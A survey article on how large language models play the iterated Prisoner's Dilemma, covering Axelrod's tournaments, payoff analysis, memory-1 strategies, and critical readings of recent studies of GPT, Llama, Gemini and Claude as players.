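# Large language models in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

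## The game, Axelrod's tournaments and how players are measured

In each round of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two players who both cooperate score more than two who both defect. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long used the game to study how self-interested parties come to cooperate without an authority to make them. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the game, and a simple strategy called Tit for Tat won both. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same game, and have mostly described the results using Axelrod's vocabulary.

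### The payoffs

Each round has four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for the points a player earns in each. Axelrod used these numbers, and most later work has kept them.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The payoffs must meet two conditions for this game to be a Prisoner's Dilemma. First, they must rank T > R > P > S, which makes defection the better reply to either move. With the usual numbers, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Second, 2R must be greater than T + S, so that players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. With the same numbers, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

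### Why the end of the match matters

If both players know that a match lasts ten rounds, each does best to defect in round ten, as in a single game, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens, cooperating in round nine cannot encourage later cooperation, so each should defect there too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. This argument is called backward induction. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, concludes from it that players who know the length of the match have no incentive to cooperate.

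Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes about its opponent. Defecting earlier is best only for a player who expects the opponent to reason in the same way. Against Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, the best plan for ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 points, compared with 14 for defecting throughout. Cooperating through round nine therefore does not show that a player is incapable of backward induction, but a player that still cooperates in round ten scores two points less than it could have.

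The analysis changes if the players do not know when the match will end. Let d be the probability that the match continues after any given round, so the termination probability is 1 − d. The next round counts d times as much as the present one, and the round after that d² times as much. A player who scores x points every round therefore has an expected total of x/(1 − d).

Now take an opponent that plays Grim Trigger: it cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. Cooperating with it throughout earns

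R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

Defecting at once earns T in the first round and, since Grim Trigger never cooperates again, P in every later round:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d).

Cooperation is at least as good when R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting the terms in d gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, both plans are worth 6 points. Postponing the defection does not help, because the rest of the match looks the same from every round.

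The threshold is higher for Tit for Tat. It returns to cooperation as soon as its opponent does, so an opponent can alternate between defecting and cooperating and collect T, S, T, S and so on. Axelrod gives a second threshold for this case, (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with the usual payoffs. A match lasts two rounds on average when d = 0.5 and three when d = 2/3, so Tit for Tat's forgiveness requires only one more round on average.

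Even when d is high, the best reply to an opponent that always defects is to defect, however long the match lasts. If the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every opponent, and this result led Axelrod to try a tournament.

### The two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first of Axelrod's tournaments. Fourteen entrants, most of whom had published on game theory, submitted programs that chose each move based on the match so far. In a round-robin, each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod added up the scores. Matches lasted 200 rounds, so a player earned 600 points for unbroken mutual cooperation and 200 for unbroken mutual defection. The winner, with an average of 504 points per match, was Tit for Tat, the shortest program, submitted by the mathematician Anatol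 Rapoport.

The second tournament had 62 entries from six countries, plus the random program. All the entrants had a detailed analysis of the first tournament. Axelrod now told them that a match had a 0.00346 chance of ending after any given move, so they could no longer know which round would be last. In practice, he drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Although anyone could have submitted Tit for Tat, only Rapoport did, and it won again.

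Axelrod explained these victories by a few properties, which later researchers have also applied to language models. A strategy is nice if it is never the first to defect. In the first tournament the eight nice entries averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. A strategy is retaliatory if it answers an uncalled-for defection by defecting. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, and it came 24th because other entrants had written programs that probed for lenient opponents. One of these programs never defected twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never punished it.

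The last of the three main properties is forgiveness, a return to cooperation after the opponent has defected. Axelrod contrasts Tit for Tat with Grim Trigger, which he calls the least forgiving and lowest-scoring of the nice entries. However, in the score table that Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reprint in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Grim Trigger has 473 points and another nice entry has 472. Still, both trail Tit for Tat by about 30 points.

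Tit for Tat's forgiveness has limits. One entry, JOSS, played like Tit for Tat but defected without provocation about one time in ten. In their match, JOSS's first such defection led the two programs to take turns defecting, each in response to the other's last defection. A second led both to defect for the rest of the match. The final score was 241 to 236, when each could have had 600 by cooperating throughout.

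### A rank depends on the field

Axelrod did not claim that Tit for Tat is the best way to play, and he listed three rules that would have beaten it in the first tournament. Rapoport and colleagues object that Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, and that it comes last if the first tournament's programs are ranked by matches won. This objection seems weak to me, because a player who cares only about beating its opponent is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their other test is more convincing. They split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with a final between the group winners, in all 756,756 possible ways. Tit for Tat won 11% of these contests, and the original runner-up won 30%.

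In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the entries' surviving Fortran code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repeats. A more elaborate relative of it, submitted by Otto Borufsen, won 31%, so different random numbers could well have produced a different winner. The entries cooperated in 75% of their moves, probably because many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with the previous champion. When Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies from a modern software library, Tit for Tat dropped out of the top 16. Most of the strategies ranked above it were ones that computers had optimised by trial and error.

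Random errors can also affect which strategy wins. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive the other's move, and Tit for Tat still won. Knight and colleagues found that it did not win the second tournament when each move had a 1% chance of being flipped.

The broadest evidence comes from *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), which reports about 45,600 tournaments between randomly drawn fields of 3 to 195 strategies. Some tournaments had a fixed length, some had a random ending, and some had noise. No strategy did well in all of these settings. An earlier version, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), found that Tit for Tat's median finish in ordinary tournaments was respectable but not outstanding, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is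 first place and 1 is last.

Glynatsi and colleagues support part of Axelrod's advice. They find that niceness helps when matches are long or free of noise, quick retaliation when they are short, and generosity when they are noisy. Contrary to Axelrod, they also find that it helps to be clever and a little envious, and that winners tend to cooperate about as often as the average member of their field. Ten of the top fifteen strategies in ordinary tournaments had trained against opponents from the same library, which somewhat weakens the case for cleverness. But it is hard to dispute that a strategy's success depends on its field. The same applies to a language model, so finishing first among ten cooperative programs is little evidence of how it would do among ten hostile ones.

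### Describing a player by four probabilities

The usual way to describe a player independently of the field is to list its conditional cooperation probabilities, which are how often it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For example, P(C|CD) is the probability that a player cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its opponent defected. The player's own move is always written first. These four probabilities and an opening move completely define a memory-1 strategy. The best-known strategies are all memory-1, including Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and otherwise switches.

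| Strategy | Opening move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim Trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grim Trigger needs to remember only the previous round, even to punish an old defection. Once it has defected, its own last move is a defection, and the zeros after DC and DD keep it defecting for good.

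The table also shows how forgiveness can be mismeasured. Against an opponent that cooperates in every round except the third, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger both defect in round four, because both have a zero after CD. The outcome of round four is therefore DC, and the two strategies differ in P(C|DC). In round five Tit for Tat cooperates, while Grim Trigger defects and goes on defecting. A measure that looks only at the round straight after a defection misses this difference and gives both a score of zero, although Axelrod uses Tit for Tat as his model of forgiveness and Grim Trigger as his example of its absence.

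Researchers do not use the word "forgiveness" consistently. Glynatsi and colleagues define it as cooperation after DC, but elsewhere in the same article they describe the rate of cooperation after CD as a tendency to forgive. Generosity is a better name for cooperation after CD. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, build the distinction into their score, which penalizes a player for continuing to defect after the opponent returns to cooperation.

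Even P(C|DC) needs careful interpretation. In a match without accidental moves, a nice player reaches DC only after the other player has defected. A player that defects unprovoked may reach DC by exploiting a cooperator, and cooperating next is then closer to remorse than to forgiveness.

The same numbers determine whether a strategy is exploitable, meaning that an opponent can gain by defecting against it. Always cooperate is clearly exploitable, because a defector scores 5 points against it every round. Win-Stay Lose-Shift is a borderline case. Against a constant defector it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector's score alternates between 5 and 1. That averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, the defector does slightly better on average than it would by cooperating if the match could end after any round.

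### How a language model becomes a player

Language models read and write text, so a researcher has to put the match into words. One way is to ask for each move as the match goes along. Fontana and colleagues gave their models a fixed prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the aim of earning as many points as possible in the long run, followed by a log of past moves, which was the model's only record of the match. After the model replied with its next action, a program added both players' moves to the log and prompted the model again. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, also stated the termination probability and asked for a written rationale before the single letter C or D.

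This procedure assumes that the model understands what it reads. Fontana and colleagues checked this by asking it questions such as what the lowest payoff was or what a player had done in round five. When an early version of the prompt left out the running point totals, Llama 2, a model from Meta, often added them up wrong. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers played each game 100 times and averaged the results.

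Alternatively, researchers can get a whole strategy from the model and have a program play it. The model may write a rule in words or code, or the researcher may build one from its answers. Pal and colleagues did the latter, asking each model 50 times for its opening move and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes. If a model cooperates in 13 of 50 answers after CD, its P(C|CD) is 0.26. The researchers also called the moves L and R and avoided the game's usual language so that the wording would not reveal the dilemma.

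Recent studies use both methods. A match played move by move shows how a model responds to a real history, but only in the situations that arise. If neither side ever defects, Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Always Cooperate produce identical records, so the match doesn't show how the model would have answered a defection. A stated strategy also covers situations that never arise in play, but a model that answers a question about one imagined round might well act differently after twenty real ones.

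## Single models against scripted opponents

A simple way to study how a language model plays is to match it against a fixed program and record its replies. The two best-known studies of this kind tested models that newer ones have long since replaced. Neither study is a full tournament like Axelrod's. In one, every player met every other, but the field included only three scripts, none of which responded to defection. The other did not match models with each other.

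### GPT-4 and a single defection

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) first tested three OpenAI models. The final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, tested five: GPT-4, the older text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Each match lasted ten rounds, which the prompt stated at the start. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. The prompt labelled the moves J and F, and the models answered with one letter.

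The models played each other and three scripts. One script always cooperated, another always defected, and a third defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. The researchers included the third to see whether a model would start cooperating with such an opponent again. Against that script, GPT-4 cooperated in round one and defected in every round after that.

The table shows what four strategies earn against the script that defects once.

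| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3–10 | Own total | Script's total | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 | 10 | 80 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Grim Trigger | 0 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Tit for Tat | 0 | 10 | 64 | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 8 | 64 | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4 made the same moves as Grim Trigger and scored 90. Tit for Tat forgives from round three onwards, so it scores 16 points fewer, but the joint total is 48 points higher. Because the script never retaliates, a forgiving player loses 2 points a round and gains nothing in return, so rarely forgiving is also good play in this match. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the script would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the maximum of 95.

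GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with the script that always cooperates, so backward induction can't explain its defections in other matches. It earned 80 points, but would have earned 82 by defecting only in the last round and 100 by defecting in every round. Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when they varied the probability that the match would continue. Some newer models also cooperate to the end. Pal and colleagues tested five models in ten-round matches with a known end, and only GPT-5 defected in the last round.

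The published scores also qualify two of the study's general statements, that GPT-4 mostly defects and that it holds a grudge. GPT-4 never defected in four of its eight matches, including the one against a copy of itself. Against Claude 2 it defected seven times and scored 43, which is possible only with one round of mutual cooperation, two rounds of being exploited and seven of mutual defection. So it must have cooperated at least once after Claude 2 had defected.

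The second statement is that GPT-4 generally played better than the others. It did beat their average, but its eight scores add up to 581, compared with 631 for Claude 2 and 640 for the script that always defects. Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and one of the scripts cooperated in every round of every match. Constant defection scores very well in a field with three such players, and GPT-4 missed those points.

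The finding about the single defection held up well when the researchers changed the prompt. They shuffled the options, used other letters, and replaced points with dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer matches and payoffs described in words. Across the combinations of letters and units, GPT-4 and the script both cooperated in at most 10% of rounds, except in two versions with coins.

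GPT-4's behavior changed much more when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player can sometimes make mistakes. It then cooperated again from round three, just as Tit for Tat would. They took the idea from experiments in which people forgave more readily if they knew that others could make mistakes. GPT-4 seems to have been unforgiving partly because the prompt had given it no innocent explanation for the defection.

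Finally, 195 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten rounds of a coordination game against GPT-4. Akata and colleagues told them that their opponent could be a person or an artificial agent. For one group, GPT-4 was prompted to predict the person's move before choosing its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this slightly increased the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated, but it had no detectable effect on people's scores. Participants also mistook GPT-4 for a human more often when it predicted first. The experiment had no group of people playing each other, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4 cooperates more or less than a person would.

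### Three models against random opponents

Fontana and colleagues released their study in 2024 and published it at a conference on web and social media in 2025. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The opponent cooperated with a set probability, α, in every round, whatever the model had done. The researchers varied α from 0 (always defect) to 1 (always cooperate) and used the usual payoffs. Each match lasted 100 rounds, and here too the researchers stated the length in the prompt.

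Before the main experiment, the researchers asked the models the comprehension questions in every round of three trial matches. They revised the prompt until Llama 2 answered well, and the other two models then did well with the same wording. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%, so misread payoffs are unlikely to explain odd play, although a model can state a payoff correctly and still not act on it.

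Fontana and colleagues also had to decide how much of the match history to include in the prompt. Against an opponent that always defects, Llama 2 settled into defection after about five to ten rounds. With the full history in the prompt, however, it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated all the time. The researchers suggest that this happened because Llama 2 favours positive words and makes poor use of long prompts. When they showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting, so they used a ten-round window for all three models. The choice made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5, but Llama 2's results reflect both the model and a memory limit that the researchers picked because it produced sensible play.

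Fontana and colleagues then scored each match on five measures.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Nice | 1 if the player is not the first to defect, otherwise 0 |
| Forgiving | forgiven defections ÷ (opponent's defections + penalties) |
| Retaliatory | reactions ÷ provocations |
| Troublemaking | uncalled-for defections ÷ occasions to provoke |
| Emulative | moves that copy the opponent's previous move ÷ (rounds − 1) |

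A penalty occurs each time the player defects, the opponent then cooperates, and the player defects again. A provocation is an uncalled-for defection by the opponent, and a reaction is the player's immediate defection in reply. The player's defection is uncalled for if it opens the match or follows the opponent's cooperation. The player has an occasion to provoke each time the opponent cooperates.

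The researchers also compared each record with eight known strategies, using a method that economists developed for human players. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, set out the calculation for the same method. It assumes that a player follows some strategy but makes the wrong move with a small probability γ. If a strategy predicts m of a player's moves correctly and misses n, the probability of that record under the strategy is

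(1 − γ)^m × γ^n.

The method then looks for the mix of strategies, and the value of γ, that make all the records together most probable.

Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds at every α below 1, but in nearly all rounds when the opponent always cooperated. Its play most closely matched Grim Trigger at every α. Llama 2 hardly cooperated until α passed 0.4, then its cooperation rose fairly abruptly, most steeply between 0.6 and 0.7. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with mostly hostile opponents and did not always cooperate even with one that never defected. Both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled Grim Trigger at low α and Always Cooperate once α exceeded about 0.6. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, did not change the overall pattern in the two models the researchers rechecked.

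On the behavioural measures, all three models were usually nice. At low α they retaliated often and rarely went back to cooperating. At higher α, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more forgiving and less troublemaking, while Llama 3 stayed troublemaking and unforgiving until α reached 1. Tit for Tat is nice, forgiving and retaliatory, but no model was all three at the same α.

The niceness scores are less impressive than they look, because once the opponent has defected, a model can defect any number of times and still count as nice. Llama 3 could therefore be both nice and troublemaking. When α is 0.5, the opponent has an 87.5% chance of defecting within the first three rounds. The measure is most informative when the opponent never defects, and even GPT-3.5, the lowest scorer, was above 0.5 in that case.

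### Cooperating with a random opponent costs points

A random opponent doesn't react to anything, so a player can't earn its cooperation or lose it. Only the current round matters. With the usual payoffs, the expected scores in a round are

cooperate: 3α + 0(1 − α) = 3α

defect: 5α + 1(1 − α) = 1 + 4α.

Defecting therefore earns 1 + α points more. For any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the difference is α(T − R) + (1 − α)(P − S), which is positive because T > R and P > S. The best reply to every random opponent is therefore to defect in every round. Fontana and colleagues chose the memory window reasoning that defection is the only logical answer to a constant defector, but it is also the only logical answer to every other opponent in their experiment.

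Against an opponent that cooperates with probability α = 0.7, constant defection earns an average of 380 points over 100 rounds and constant cooperation earns 210. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, so on average it lost at most 51 of those 380 points. The researchers call its play exploitative, but it was also close to optimal for a model told to get as many points as possible. Cooperating gives up more points as α rises, so the models that cooperated more with more cooperative opponents lost more points each time they did so.

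The models were not told that the opponent was random. To a player that has never defected, an opponent that always cooperates looks the same as Tit for Tat, and cooperating with Tit for Tat is right until the last round. That could justify Llama 3's sudden change at α = 1, where it earned about 300 points out of a possible 500. Steady cooperation with an opponent that keeps defecting for no reason is harder to defend. The experiment mostly measures how much unprovoked defection a model tolerates, and tolerating it never raises the model's score here.

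### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies conflict less when their results are compared model by model. One became known for an unforgiving GPT-4 and the other for models that are "nicer than humans". GPT-4 and Llama 3 both played much like Grim Trigger, and Fontana and colleagues note that Llama 3's caution fits the earlier findings. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were the lenient models.

The opponents differed too. The script that defects once always cooperates afterwards, so a model has nine chances to forgive the same offence. A random opponent soon defects again unless α is close to 1. A model that cooperates often for any reason tends to look forgiving in those matches, even if it ignores the opponent's last move.

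Llama 2 is the only model in both studies, and its behaviour differed with the set-up. Akata and colleagues found that it cooperated in all ten rounds against a constant defector, scoring zero. In the other study it learned to defect against the same kind of opponent, but only after five to ten rounds. Akata and colleagues' matches lasted only ten rounds, which may explain part of the difference. Alternatively, Llama 2 may not have been responding to the game at all in those matches. It also chose the same option every time in the coordination game, even in the role where that option earned it fewer points. The researchers had already excluded smaller versions of Llama 2 from the main experiments because they nearly always picked whichever option came first. If the large version had a similar habit, its perfect record of cooperation isn't evidence of niceness.

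### Comparisons with people

*Nicer Than Humans* compares models with people, but Fontana and colleagues ran no human experiments themselves. They relied on earlier ones, chiefly those in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). In those experiments, each person played between 23 and 77 matches, each ending after a random number of rounds, so they could learn from experience. The models played matches of a fixed and known length, started afresh each time and faced opponents that never reacted.

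The people and the models also faced different conditions. People mostly defected when the reward for cooperation was low and the match was likely to end soon. The researchers compare this with how models played against opponents that defected often. They conclude that models are more cooperative than people in hostile conditions, because the models resembled Grim Trigger and the people resembled Always Defect. But Grim Trigger cooperates only until the opponent's first defection, which takes 1/(1 − α) rounds on average. At α = 0.3 that is 1.4 rounds, so the two strategies differ by one or two moves in a hundred.

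Better human benchmarks exist for parts of the study's design. For games with a known ending, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) brings together the evidence and finds that the game's parameters strongly affect how much people cooperate at first, which is a good reason not to apply human figures from one game to another. For scripted opponents, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a program, for payoffs in the same proportions as Axelrod's. Those programs reacted to the students' moves, so this isn't a direct match either. The LLM study's title also generalises from three models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer ones and measured cooperation rates from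 1.5% to 71.5%, with the human average roughly in the middle.

Anwar and Georgalos ran a fairer test by having people play against GPT-5.2 for money, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the group that could not chat with the model, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of matches, while people did so in 50% to 65%. Cooperation broke down in 64% of the matches, and in nearly all of those the person defected first. By Axelrod's definition, GPT-5.2 was clearly nicer than the people it played. However, the participants knew they were playing an AI, and the study had no group of people playing each other without chat, so some of the participants' defections may have been a reaction to playing an AI.

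GPT-5.2 also punished for longer than people did. Without chat, its punishments lasted 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 for people across the groups. Anwar and Georgalos see a parallel with the unforgiving GPT-4, but their own estimates suggest otherwise. Tit for Tat accounts for 90% of the model's play without chat, and Grim Trigger for about 8%. Tit for Tat also keeps defecting for as long as its opponent does, and the researchers estimate that 40% of the people in this group were constant defectors. A long punishment is unforgiving only if the other player has gone back to cooperating, and the average length doesn't show how often that happened.

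In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026), Gao and Raffo asked whether small open models can reproduce human play. They compared the models with the people in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), who played 100 rounds either with one partner or with a new partner each time. Gao and Raffo used the same payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0) and the same neutral labels, blue and yellow. The opponent was another model agent, not a script. For the version with changing partners, they told one agent that its opponent would change and paired it with an agent that had no memory.

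People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones, as one would expect if they cooperate partly to encourage the same partner to cooperate later. None of the five models showed a similar drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Falcon and Gemma stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. Gao and Raffo describe Phi as relatively close to people in the fixed version, but it cooperated in 28.0% of those rounds, half the human rate.

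These results are good evidence against using such models as stand-ins for human participants, but weaker evidence that the models are nice. A model that typed the letter for blue every time without understanding the rules would have the same record as Qwen, and because Qwen's opponents never defected, its matches can't show whether it understood them. Gao and Raffo also leave repeated runs to future work. Each model's figure therefore comes from a single match of 100 rounds, and Phi's rise from 28% to 50% could be partly due to how its first few rounds happened to go.

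## Tournaments in which models choose each move

In a tournament, some of a model's opponents are other models. Many of the opponents respond to its moves, unlike a random opponent, so the model can often get them to cooperate.

### Seven evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments in which successful players multiplied. Six began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. The classic strategies included Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, a random player and a Bayesian player, which estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and picks the best reply. Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the rest used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four were small or inexpensive models that their developers have since replaced.

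Each tournament had five phases. Each phase was a round-robin, and a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after any round. The researchers then changed the number of copies of each strategy. If N is a strategy's current number of copies, F its average score per move, and F̄ the average of F across the strategies still present, its provisional new number is

N × (F / F̄)².

A strategy that scores 20% above average therefore grows by 44%. The researchers rounded the results to whole numbers, then added copies of the best strategy or removed copies of the worst to restore the population to its original size.

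With so few copies, rounding matters a lot. A strategy with two copies keeps both if it scores between about 87% and 112% of the average. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases, and even the random player survived. A mediocre score is enough to survive under this rule, although Payne and Alloui-Cros treat the models' survival as a sign of strategic ability. The models ranked between fourth and ninth of twelve by score per move.

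| Tournament | Gemini's cooperation | OpenAI model's cooperation | Final copies (Gemini, OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2, 2 |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2, 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2, 3 |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2, 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16, 0 |
| Newer models, 10%, random player re-added each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | 3, 2 |
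| Three developers, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 6, 3 |

The last tournament started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and the random player. Claude cooperated on 95.8% of its moves and finished with five copies.

Payne and Alloui-Cros find it puzzling that OpenAI's model did not become less cooperative as matches got shorter. But when the chance of a match ending after each round rises from 10% to 25%, a player facing Grim Trigger or Tit for Tat has no reason to cooperate less. The probability of continuing falls from 0.9 to 0.75, which is still above the thresholds at which steady cooperation is the best reply to those strategies. When the chance of ending is 75%, the probability of continuing is only 0.25, well below both thresholds, so steady cooperation is no longer the best reply to either strategy.

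### The tournament with very short matches

In the 75% tournament, Gemini defected almost every time and grew from two copies to sixteen. The other eight survivors were copies of Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens with a defection and then copies its opponent. OpenAI's model was gone by the third phase.

In Payne and Alloui-Cros's data, OpenAI's model defected in about five of every six rounds after an opponent exploited it, although they describe its play as unconditional cooperation. It rarely had the chance to retaliate, because the average match lasted 1.33 rounds and most of its moves were opening moves. The model failed to adjust its opening move to the short matches, but it was no more naive than Tit for Tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments. Tit for Tat also opens by cooperating, and it died out at the same point.

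Gemini averaged 2.207 points per move and OpenAI's model averaged 2.171. The averages are probably this close because they cover different phases. OpenAI's model played only in the first two, when most opponents still opened by cooperating. Gemini also played in the last two, when only habitual defectors remained and nearly every move earned 1 point. To average 2.2 overall, Gemini must have scored far more than OpenAI's model while both were still playing.

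### How the models responded to defection

The conditional cooperation probabilities show more clearly how the newer models differed.

| Model and tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 1.000 | 0.167 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini, random player re-added | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.116 |
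| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, random player re-added | 0.991 | 0.110 | 0.188 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o mini, three developers | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three developers | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, three developers | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |

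Outside the 75% tournament, all three models nearly always continued mutual cooperation, but they differed in how they played after a defection. After DC, when Tit for Tat cooperates and Grim Trigger defects, Gemini was closer to Grim Trigger, Claude was the most forgiving, and GPT-4o mini was in between. Some of Gemini's continued defection was good play, because returning to cooperation with a random player only loses points.

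Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more in the last tournament because it recognised that its opponents were not simple automatons. Gemini's four probabilities hardly support this, since they are close to those from the tournament with the re-added random player. A player that almost always continues mutual cooperation will cooperate often when its opponents are cooperative, whether or not it knows who they are.

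Each tournament ran only once, so small differences in the final numbers mean little. At 10%, GPT-4o mini finished one copy ahead of Gemini after scoring 2.803 points per move to Gemini's 2.793. When the researchers kept re-adding a random player, Gemini finished one copy ahead. They take this as evidence that Gemini adapts better, but a second run could easily have gone the other way. The collapse at 75% is much too large to dismiss as chance.

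### Do the written rationales drive the moves?

The models wrote a short rationale before each of almost 32,000 moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that these rationales show reasoning rather than recall of what others have written about the game. They give three reasons: the models faced opponents and random endings that their training data could not have covered, they played differently despite presumably having been trained on the same literature, and their rationales responded to events in the match.

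None of this rules out the possibility that the models are recalling strategies from their training texts. A model can apply a memorized strategy such as Tit for Tat to a new opponent. Textbooks also commonly advise defecting when the game is nearly one-shot, and two models could easily have learned different rules from similar texts.

The researchers also point to correlations between rationales and moves. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2% of the time if the rationale discussed the opponent's thinking, and never otherwise. But a rationale for retaliating will almost always mention the opponent, so the same correlation would appear if the model chose first and justified its choice afterwards. The labelling was also loose, since one of the two language models that classified a sample of the rationales counted almost any reference to the opponent's past moves as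 modelling its thinking.

Mistakes in the rationales are better evidence that the rationales influence the moves. In the 75% tournament, Gemini once calculated that a match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure was 1.33, and then cooperated, which it very rarely did. In another match, OpenAI's model cooperated again just after its opponent had defected, writing that both players had always cooperated. Both moves fit the mistaken rationale better than the facts. But these are only two examples out of thousands, and OpenAI's model may have been going to cooperate anyway and produced the false history to justify the move.

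A stronger test is to change the model's reasoning and see whether its move changes. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter open model in 250 matches against five scripted opponents. They stopped the reasoning after each sentence and measured which script the model identified as its opponent and how likely it was to defect. They also deleted individual sentences and measured how this changed the model's predictions for the text that followed.

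The model usually settled on a guess about the opponent's strategy before it settled on a move. The guess stabilised after a median of 29% of the reasoning text against a constant defector and 88% against Tit for Tat, while the move stabilised only at about 98%. Deleting a sentence that summarised the opponent's record also changed what came later, which is direct evidence that the model's reasoning depended partly on the text.

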